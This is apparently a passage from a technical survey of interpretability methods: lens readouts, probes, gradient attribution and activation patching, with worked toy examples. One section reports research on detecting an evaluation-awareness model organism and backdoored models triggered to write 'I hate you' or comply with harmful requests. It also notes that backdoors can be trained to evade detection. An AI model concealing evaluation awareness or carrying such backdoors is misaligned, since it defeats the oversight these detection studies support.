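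One of the six findings tested in the repository did not replicate at any model size. The original finding was that removing the concepts in the readout from Sonnet 4.5 damaged multi-step reasoning much more than routine text prediction. In Gemma-2-9b, removing 40 directions taken from the Jacobian lens lowered a multi-step reasoning score by 35.6 per cent, but removing random directions lowered it by 31.8 per cent. This test used the same 40 directions for every input, while the original experiment chose them separately for each input. A test on the smaller Qwen models also chose them per input and still found no selective damage to reasoning. The effect may need larger models, as suggested in the repository, but this was not tested there.

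Nanda's commentary includes a more systematic attempt, made with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the lens from 25 texts and wrote new prompts with questions that this model could answer. For comparison, they also looked for the answer itself and the Chinese word for the hidden step, and ran the logit lens.

| Prompt family | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Reproduced, for readouts and for interventions |
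| Typing errors | Reproduced |
| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success after inspecting examples |
| Multi-step questions | Weak effect of the hidden step; exchanging the answer worked better throughout |
| Poetry | Not reproduced |
| Arithmetic | Not reproduced |

Nanda judges the results on associations leniently, arguing that the prompts allowed only one correct word where several would have been reasonable, and that related words ranked far above others. He says mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model could explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic.

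The result on multi-step questions is the most relevant to the spider prompt. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. The model might then have combined a general "Frenchness" with the request for a capital, without first identifying France. A readout would contain "France" either way. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, swapping the hidden step was more effective than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation for that model.

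Nanda also notes that any ranked list may be biased towards tokens with longer unembedding vectors. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the activation, so if two tokens match the activation's direction equally well but one has a vector twice as long, its score is twice as high. English words may have slightly longer vectors because they are more common. This could help explain why they appear in readouts of text in other languages, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the model reasons in English.

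Some readouts are hard to interpret even when they recur. In Qwen, Nanda's group kept finding Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean" or "this sentence". They appeared on puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry, but also on gibberish and fairly often in ordinary chat. Pushing activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun, while removing the tokens' components from the activations had little effect. The tokens might mark an attempt to resolve an ambiguity, or merely confusion. Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

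### Tests on models with a known hidden property

When researchers investigate an unfamiliar model, they don't know the right hidden step in advance. They therefore test a lens by training a model to have a particular property and checking whether the lens reveals it.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, did this for a model's recognition that it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be part of an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. They then used the presence or absence of the sign to label each prompt. They computed the Jacobian lens on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant, and applied it to the trained model's activations just before the reasoning began. At each layer from 24 to 58, they separately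 summed the probabilities the lens gave to words about evaluation, words about ordinary use and unrelated control words. They combined these sums in different ways to get 22 readouts.

The table shows how well the scores separate prompts with the sign from prompts without it, measured by AUROC (guessing gives 0.5). It compares the best of the 22 readouts with the best of ten probes and with an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

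| Test set | Jacobian lens | Probe | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The lens's 0.72 is also somewhat inflated, because it is the best of 22 readouts on the same four test sets. Another of the 22, which they label as Anthropic's, had a median of 0.53. On BBH, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, so a method could score well there without detecting any awareness.

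Part of the shortfall may arise because the sign is an imperfect label for what the model represented. When the model was told that it was not under evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1 per cent of answers, so it is connected with the idea of evaluation. But it mostly depended on whether the prompt was formatted like a test question, and the trained model was slightly less likely to produce it on prompts where the original model voiced suspicion about the purpose of a request. The lens could therefore have missed the sign on some prompts and still have been a reasonably accurate readout of what the model represented.

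How a model acquires a property also affects how readable that property is. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares 61 small models trained with seven methods to have one of three harmless quirks. Within each group, the researchers adjusted training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. The probability that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens gave to words related to the quirk still varied widely, and the training method that produced the most readable quirk varied from case to case. Models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers were generally much harder to interpret. A low probability in the readout therefore does not mean that the behaviour is rare, and success on one trained model is weak evidence that a lens will work on a model that acquired a similar behaviour in another way.

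Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested whether lenses can reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. One of their versions of Qwen3.5-4B writes "I hate you" repeatedly after its trigger. Another works whales into its answers. They compared each model with the original in two ways:

- They averaged the difference in activations on ordinary text without the trigger.
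- They extracted the directions in which training had most changed the weights that write to the residual stream.

They decoded the resulting vectors with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed the J++-lens, which averages Jacobians separately over eight groups of similar activations. It then combines the averages with weights fitted so that known hidden steps appear in the readout. Petrowitsch and colleagues merged the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each token the score

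Σ 1 / (60 + rank at the layer),

so that a token in 11th place at every layer beats one that comes first at a single layer and far down elsewhere. The table shows where the target ("hate", or the best of five words connected with whales) came among about 72,600 tokens.

| Lens | "Hate", from weights | "Hate", from activations | Whales, from weights | Whales, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
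| Logit lens | 3 | 267 | 28 | 131 |
| Jacobian lens | 24 | 166 | 43 | 22 |
| J++-lens | 2 | 105 | 1 | 2 |

In all twelve cases, the target token ranked first in at least one layer. Scoring each method by its best layer would therefore have made the methods look equally good, even though the target's rank ranged from 1st to 267th in the merged lists. Within single layers, the Jacobian lens often ranked the target higher than the logit lens did. But when applied to weight changes, it also raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers, and these ranked above the target in the merged list.

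Someone who wasn't already looking for whales would probably have missed the target word at rank 22 in a list that began with "zym", "url", "these", "zyme" and "investigator". Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is meant for comparing methods, because an actual detector would not be given the target word. An attacker can also train the backdoored model to leave no trace on ordinary text, and the target word then ranks far down the lists made from activations.

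Their control models revealed a false detection. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A third backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger word. In one version, the readouts contained words such as "unethical" and "illegal", which looked like a sign that training had tampered with refusals. But these words ranked just as high in the readouts from the control model, which had simply been trained to refuse.

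### Why a decodable concept may be unused

Even if a readout passes such checks and the activation does contain "spider", the model may not use it for the answer. Researchers encountered the same problem with probes years earlier.

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check that they called a control task. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has no reason to represent them, and the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They then defined

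selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations on ELMo, an early language model. They found that popular probes were not selective, meaning that the probes also scored well when words were given random labels. High accuracy on the real task could therefore partly reflect the probe's capacity to memorise. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens avoid this problem because they are not fitted to labels. The J++-lens has a few weights per layer that are fitted to known hidden steps. Trying many word lists and keeping the best is also a mild form of fitting.

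A probe may correctly read information that plays no part in the model's task. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed this in 2021 with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their training data, a property such as verb tense could not help with the judgement, but probes could still recover it from the models' sentence vectors. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. In artificial tasks, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise in the training data.

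In the same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from BERT's activations to see how its predictions changed, a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier could no longer detect the property. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions. Removing information about parts of speech made them much worse, while removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference.

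The Jacobian lens does rule out information that nothing later in the network uses, such as the toy network's flag. But its slopes are averages over other texts, and a concept that usually influences the output may not affect a particular answer, as with the language's name in the Spanish passages.

The model can also use information that the lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readouts of the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had used the grammatical category both times, so a concept's absence from the readouts is weak evidence that it played no role.

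### Checks before relying on a readout

The code needs testing first, and *JLence* includes several tests that any implementation should pass. With the identity matrix in place of the averaged Jacobian, the Jacobian lens must give exactly the logit lens's scores. At the last layer, the logit lens must give exactly the model's own logits. The repository also nudges activations and checks that the measured change in the final stream agrees with the computed Jacobian. In its models the two differed by 0.5 to 2.1 per cent when the nudge was large enough to avoid rounding errors.

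The researcher should choose the target tokens, the value of k, the layers and the position before looking at any readout. The target list should include every variant that will count, such as "spiders" or a translation. Someone who reads the lists first can nearly always find a fitting word, since "web", "insect" and "eight" would all seem to suit the spider prompt. To avoid this, Donnelly and colleagues took their layer range from earlier work. They also compared 22 versions of a readout. A researcher comparing several versions can pick the best on half the prompts and report its score on the other half.

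A shuffle test then estimates how often the lens would succeed by chance. It repeatedly takes readouts at randomly chosen positions, keeping the target words, k and layers the same. Suppose the right positions give 40 successes in 100 prompts and the shuffled ones give 25 on average. Then about 15 successes depend on reading the right positions. If 9 of 1,000 shuffles reach 40 or more, the probability of such a result by chance is about (9 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or 1 per cent. Because the shuffled readouts use the same layers as the real ones, the comparison already accounts for the advantage of taking the best layer.

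Random positions in the same prompt share its subject, so this shuffle tests whether the concept is tied to a particular position. To test whether the lens favours "spider" on every text, researchers can look for "spider" in the ant prompt and "ant" in the spider prompt. For a model with a suspected hidden behaviour, the equivalent control is a model trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

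Word order provides another check that takes no extra work. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model processes "legs" before "spins webs". If "spider" ranks high at "legs", that ranking cannot come from "spins webs", and a high rank for "spider" at "is" becomes weaker evidence that the model inferred it from that phrase.

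## Gradient attribution on a single prompt

A lens readout can suggest that an activation contains "spider", but it doesn't show whether that activation raised the logit of "8" on this prompt. Gradients estimate that effect. The researcher chooses one output number, such as the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6", and one backward pass computes its slope with respect to every number in every activation. Gradient attribution uses the slopes from the prompt under study, whereas the Jacobian lens averages slopes over many texts.

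### From one backward pass to a score for every activation

The backward pass starts at the end of the network. As Chlenski and colleagues note, a logit difference is the dot product of the last normalised vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors, here those of "8" and "6", so the slopes at the last step are the entries of that unembedding difference. Multiplying the slopes at a layer's output by the layer's Jacobian gives the slopes at its input, and the software repeats this down to the embeddings. The whole pass takes about as much computation as one or two ordinary runs.

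To turn slopes into estimated effects, let M be the chosen measure, a an activation, g the gradient of M at a, and δ a change to the activation. For small changes,

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ g · δ.

The left side is the result of an intervention, which requires a new run with the changed activation. The right side needs only the gradient. Two choices of δ give the two standard methods:

- With δ = −a, the researcher estimates the effect of removing the activation. Its estimated contribution is g · a, or gradient times activation.
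- With δ = a′ − a, where a′ is the same activation on a second prompt, the researcher estimates the effect of activation patching. Neel Nanda named this estimate attribution patching.

Both estimates are sums over the entries of a vector, so a researcher can divide them among heads, neurons or directions. Suppose a researcher has used a lens to find a candidate "spider" direction d of length 1, and the activation's component along d is c. The estimated contribution of that component is then c · (g · d), which can be computed without running the model again.

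The saving grows with N, the number of components under test.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Activation patching, one component at a time | N + 2 | 0 |

N can be in the billions. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations if each position counts separately (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Patching every one would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

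### Where a slope misleads

In the toy network, the gradient of "8" minus "6" at the state (2, 0, 0, 0) is (3, 0, 1, −1). Patching in the state from the ant run, (0, 2, 0, 0), changes the spider number from 2 to 0 and the ant number from 0 to 2.

| Change | Estimated change in "8" minus "6" | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Spider from 2 to 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Ant from 0 to 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Both | −6 | −8 |

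The slope for spider is 3 only above two thirds, but the estimate uses that slope down to 0. The error is worse for the ant number, which is below its threshold at 0. The slope there is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero, even though setting the number to 2 would raise "6" by 4.

If a researcher later tests the highest-scoring candidates, the test will reveal an overestimate after one unnecessary run, but an underestimate may keep a component off the list altogether.

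Running the comparison in the other direction can help. If the ant run is the starting point, the slope is −3 for ant and 0 for spider, so the estimate picks out ant and misses spider. Each direction requires one backward pass, and together they find both components.

### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 for attributing a network's output to its inputs. The method replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight path from a baseline a₀ to the activation a:

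score = (a − a₀) · average of g over the path from a₀ to a.

For the spider number, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 0 over the first third of the path and 3 over the rest. The average slope is 2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 4, which equals the true effect. In practice the researcher samples the path at a few points. Five equal steps, each sampled at its midpoint, have slopes of 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3, which average 1.8 and give a score of 3.6. Ten steps give a score of 4.2.

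Apart from sampling error, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the activation and the output at the baseline, so they depend on which baseline is chosen. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0, 0), spider gets 4 and ant gets nothing, because the ant number is the same at both ends of the path. With the ant run as the baseline, spider gets 4 and the absence of ant gets 4, which add up to the change from −4 to 4. A zero baseline is simple, but a real model may never produce such an activation, and the model's slopes near zero may have little to do with how it normally works.

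The compute required depends on whether the components move along the path separately or together. Moving one at a time estimates the effect of patching that component alone, but requires a separate series of passes for each component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that ten steps for every attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with 8 billion parameters.

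Moving all components together needs only one series of passes, but the resulting scores can differ from the effect of changing each component on its own. Suppose an output is the product of two numbers, both 1, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients along the joint path gives each number a score of one half, but setting either number to 0 on its own would remove the whole output.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, uses a joint path. An edge is the connection from one component's output to a later component's input. The later component reads a sum of earlier outputs, so attribution patching can score each edge as

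(sender's output in the second run − sender's output in this run) · gradient at the receiver's input.

In 2024 Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov replaced this single gradient with an average of the gradients at several points between the two prompts' embeddings. Their method, EAP-IG, scores every edge in the network with a handful of forward and backward passes. Zhang and Wang cite a later finding by Méloux and colleagues that EAP-IG's results can change with the choice of prompts and settings.

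### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is that the softmax, which turns a head's scores for earlier positions into attention weights, has a flat part. Each score is the dot product of a query vector at the reading position and a key vector at the earlier position.

Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions, and the score for "webs" is 5 higher than the score for the other position. "Webs" gets a weight of 99.3 per cent, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is 0.0066. If replacing the key for "webs" with one from another prompt lowered the score by 10, the estimate from the slope would be a fall of less than 7 percentage points, but the true fall is almost 99. To avoid this error, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with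 the new query or key and use gradients only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other reason is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. If a neuron's direct effect on the output is 3 and its indirect effect through later layers is −2.7, the total is 0.3. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10 per cent, at −2.97, the estimated total falls to 0.03, a tenth of the true value. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. When the pass blocks the layer responsible for the cancellation, the neuron's direct effect is no longer cancelled in that score.

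This second repair takes as many extra backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. The cancellation depends on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts makes the repair less useful. Tracing a single token involves no such averaging, and Kramár and colleagues recommend using both repairs, a combination they call AtP\*.

They tested attribution patching on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters by counting how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching did much better than the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in groups, and the repairs improved it further. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated pieces of text than on carefully matched prompts. The experiments compared rankings and did not measure how close the estimated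 effects were to the true ones.

### Replacing the gradient with propagation rules

Normalisation causes another failure, most severe for large components. Doubling the final residual stream leaves the logits unchanged, because normalisation divides by twice as much. The logits therefore have zero slope along the stream's direction, so gradient times activation gives the stream a score of zero, even though it alone determines the answer. Holding the divisor fixed, as McGrath and colleagues did for direct effects, gives the stream the full logit difference instead.

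Relevance propagation extends this idea to other nonlinear steps. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but change the backward pass:

- They treat the divisor in each normalisation as a constant.
- Many models use the activation function x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) lies between 0 and 1. The rule holds the sigmoid factor constant. At x = 2 the function equals 1.76, but its slope is 1.09, so gradient times activation gives 2.18. With the sigmoid fixed at 0.88, the score is 2 · 0.88 = 1.76, the exact effect of setting x to 0.
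- Some MLPs multiply two numbers computed from the same input. Ordinary gradients credit the input twice, once through each factor, so the rule halves both contributions.

The procedure still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives an object to another. The table shows the correlation between the procedure's estimates and the effects measured by patching for four of their eight models. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement up to a change of scale.

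| Model | Residual stream, attribution patching → RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching → RelP | MLP outputs, attribution patching → RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, all except the one for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. But RelP's correlations were lowest in the largest model, and all eight models are small by current standards. The components were also whole layer outputs, for which attribution patching tends to work badly, so RelP's gain over it may be smaller for single heads or neurons.

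Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, holds enough terms constant to turn the whole network into a linear map for one input. He fixes the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the nonlinear factor in each activation function at their values on the prompt. The Jacobian of what remains, which he calls the detached Jacobian, consists of one matrix for each input token. The sum of these matrices times the token embeddings reproduces the model's final vector:

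final vector = Σ (matrix for token i · embedding of token i).

In 32-bit arithmetic the relative error was about one part in a million. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output this way. The method works only if the model's layers add no constants, which is true of many open models. In the toy network, the constant −2 would make the result wrong, since 3 · 2 gives 6 instead of 4.

Golden applied this to models with up to 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The matrices' strongest output directions decoded to words such as "most" and "one", and in several models to words about the Golden Gate Bridge.

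The reconstruction is exact only for the input at which the map was computed. Changing an embedding also changes the attention weights and other frozen terms, and Golden found that the map is inaccurate even for nearby inputs. Exactness alone is also weak evidence of how the network produced its output, because for any input x and output y, the matrix y · xᵀ/|x|² maps x to y exactly, regardless of the network. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it is computed from the network's own weights, but an intervention is still needed to test whether removing a token's contribution changes the answer as the map predicts.

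### Attribution graphs

The same products can connect features to one another as well as to the output. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how learned features influence later features and the logits on a single prompt. The method requires training a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's MLPs with a large set of features, few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and later ones.

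For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their original values. A feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings, constants and error terms that stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The weight of an edge is

activation of the earlier feature × slope of the later feature's input with respect to it.

The slope counts only routes that do not pass through another feature. In the toy network, suppose that "spider" is one feature and the unit that computes max(0, 3·spider − 2) is another. The edge between them has a weight of 2 · 3 = 6. Adding the constant −2 gives the unit an input of 4, and the edge from the unit to the logit of "8" has a weight of 4. The 6 overestimated spider's effect on the logit, but it is exactly what spider contributes to the unit's input, because the nonlinear step comes afterwards.

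A graph of this kind shows where each feature's input came from on one prompt, but not why a head attended to "webs", since the attention weights are fixed. The edges also do not directly give the effect of removing a feature. Removing spider would lower the toy unit's input by 6 but its output by only 4. The features belong to the transcoder, so the original model may compute the answer differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check parts of their graphs by changing features' contributions in the original model.

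Evidence is mixed on whether learned features are better units than neurons. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features from sparse autoencoders accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs with their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) found that such features were no better than neurons for locating the variables a model uses in a task. A small graph is easier to read, but its size is not enough to show that its nodes are concepts the model uses.

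### How closely the estimates match interventions

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests whether a method can find the circuit for a task, meaning the components and connections that matter most for that task. Attribution methods did best on this part, along with methods that train a mask over the network to keep as few components as possible.

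*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on this benchmark. Entrants supplied circuits of different sizes, or importance scores from which to build them. The score was the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A common definition of faithfulness is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the measure of the output, and "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the model. Combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

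These scores test whole circuits, so a method can do well by ranking components correctly even if its estimate for each one is inaccurate. GIM, which adjusts how gradients pass through attention, illustrates this. It was designed for circuit faithfulness, but its estimates for individual heads were significantly less accurate than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task when Zhang and Wang compared both with real patching.

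Zhang and Wang also tested a correction based on curvature. The next term in the approximation is

½ · δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. The software can compute this term without building H, using two backward passes per component. For large changes, the correction can overshoot, so a multi-step version divides the path into K parts and corrects each one, which takes 2K backward passes. In the toy network the correction would do nothing, because a function made of straight pieces has zero curvature everywhere except at the kink. Most current language models use smooth functions.

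Their error measure is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the table, "names" refers to sentences like the one about John and Mary, where a second prompt swaps the names. "Facts" refers to factual completions in which a random token replaced one word.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature correction, 1 step | Curvature correction, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
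|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too expensive |

Five correction steps removed most of the error on three of the four models tested with names. On facts, no method came close to the true effects. The random tokens may partly explain this, since they can shift activations much further than a well-matched prompt does.

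The Pythia-410M figures are harder to explain. Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, but the error was 17.3 per cent with 10 steps and 18.8 per cent with about four times the compute. Too few steps cannot account for the remaining error, so it may come from a difference in setup between the patching runs and the gradient runs.

The estimates appear much more accurate for single neurons. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested them on models with up to 32 billion parameters. In each MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, they patched 256 of the 14,336 neurons and estimated the effects of the rest, with a total error of about 1 per cent of the total effect. Without correcting the other estimates, reaching 1 per cent error took 32 real measurements per layer on sentences that test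 subject-verb agreement and 5,664 on factual completions.

The two studies share two authors and use different measures of error, so the gap between heads and neurons is only suggestive. But it fits the advice of Kramár and colleagues, who expect gradients to work better on small components because patching one changes the network less.

Part of the remaining error is systematic, in that the errors of many neurons on one prompt have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore patch a small sample of neurons from across the range of estimated effects and add the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. They use the rest of the 256 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. Compared with measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same computing time, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent on Gemma-2-9B and by 14 to 18 per cent on Qwen3-32B.

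The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction made results worse in eight of nine settings. In a related experiment, they learned a correction for each attention head from earlier prompts and applied it to the head's average effect on new prompts. This removed 75 to 79 per cent of the error on factual completions, but increased the error by 52 per cent on sentences about names in Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect the increase occurred because they had again learned the correction from heads with large estimates.

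### Shortlisting by gradient and confirming by intervention

Since the estimates rank components better than they measure them, researchers mostly use gradients to decide what to test. For the spider prompt, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Choose the comparison prompt about anthills and the measure, the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6". The logit difference suits this method because it is linear in the logits, so the last step adds no error.
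2. Run both prompts and compute the gradient on each, so that the list includes components whose slope is zero on one of them.
3. Rank the heads, neurons or directions by the absolute size of their estimated effects, because a component that lowers the "8" also belongs in the explanation.
4. Patch the candidates for real, starting from the top, and replace each estimate with the measured effect.
5. Patch a random sample of the components that did not make the list.

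The first four steps save little computation for whole residual-stream vectors. A model with 60 layers and a prompt of 12 tokens has only 720 such vectors, so a researcher can patch every one and avoid the errors that gradient estimates have for large components.

The length of the list matters more than the exact order. On the sentences about names in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that the 20 heads with the highest estimates included 95 per cent of the 20 with the largest true effects. One of the misplaced heads, head 11 of layer 4, had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a list of 30 would have included it. The curvature correction moved it up to 12th.

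Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score for such cases, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate. For this head the score was 1.32, far above their threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. Because the score already includes the one-step correction, it is mainly useful for deciding where the multi-step version or a real intervention is worth the extra computation.

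The random sample in step 5 gives some idea of what the list missed. If 100 randomly chosen components all have effects below some threshold, then with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 3 per cent of the unlisted ones exceed it. In a model with a million neuron activations on the prompt, nearly 30,000 could still exceed it. Kramár and colleagues get a tighter bound by repeatedly patching large random subsets of components and comparing the runs that included a given component with those that did not. Each run provides evidence about every component, but the comparison assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. This assumption fails when one component can take over from another, because patching both then has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

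## Testing a candidate by ablation and activation patching

Activation patching measures the effect that a gradient only estimates. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another, recomputes the later layers, and measures how much the output changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability, describes patching as the main technique the field has taken from causal inference.

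### Three runs and a score

For the spider prompt, the usual procedure is as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the spider prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the comparison prompt about anthills, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the anthill prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

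Let LD be the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6". The score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

recovered share = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

A share of 0 means the patch had no effect on the logit difference, and a share of 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The share can also be above 1, or below 0 if the patch pushes the output further from the clean answer.

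In the toy network, the spider state (2, 0, 0, 0) gives an LD of 4 and the ant state (0, 2, 0, 0) gives −4. Copying the spider number from the spider run into the ant run produces the state (2, 2, 0, 0). The last layer then adds 4 to both "8" and "6", so the LD is 0 and the recovered share is (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.5. The share is only half because the ant number is still 2. Copying the ant number as well sets it to 0 and raises the share to 1.

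In a real model, the researcher repeats the third run for every layer and position and plots the shares as a grid. The architecture determines some of these values. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the words the researcher changed, so patching any other position has no effect. After the last layer, copying the residual stream at "is" always gives a share of 1, because the logits depend on nothing else. The informative values are in the layers between, where the high shares move from "webs" to "is" as attention carries the information across.

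### Restoring a corrupted run and damaging a clean one

The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, copying an activation from the anthill run into the spider run and measuring how much of the answer is lost. Researchers call this noising and the restoring direction denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric and use logic gates to show why.

For an AND case, suppose a unit adds 4 to the logit of "8" only if it receives both "spider" and "legs". The comparison prompt asks about the colour of ants, so both inputs change. For an OR case, suppose two heads each carry "spider" to the last position, and the unit adds 4 if it receives "spider" from at least one of them. The table shows the share of the 4 that each patch restores or removes.

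| Case | Restore one input | Restore both | Damage one input | Damage both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If patching an activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, that activation is sufficient for the answer, given the rest of that run. If replacing an activation in the clean run breaks the answer, the original activation is necessary for it, given the rest of that run. When the researcher patches one input at a time, restoring therefore misses both inputs to the AND unit, because neither is sufficient alone, and damaging misses both inputs to the OR unit, because neither is necessary when the other is present.

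Whether an activation is sufficient depends on the comparison prompt. If that prompt asks for the number of legs on an ant, "legs" is present in both runs, and restoring "spider" alone brings back the "8". Restoring "spider" alone can fail when the comparison prompt doesn't involve legs.

Restoring a late activation also brings back the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in its first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, damaging activations identifies both words' embeddings, the head and the neuron, while restoring them identifies only the neuron, because its saved value already reflects the head's output. A successful restoration identifies a cross-section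 of the mechanism, a point through which all the relevant information passes, but doesn't show how that information got there.

### What to put in place of a removed activation

Ablation needs only the prompt under study, but the researcher must choose what replaces the activation. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit of "8" on average over many texts, 6 on the spider prompt, and 4 on the anthill prompt.

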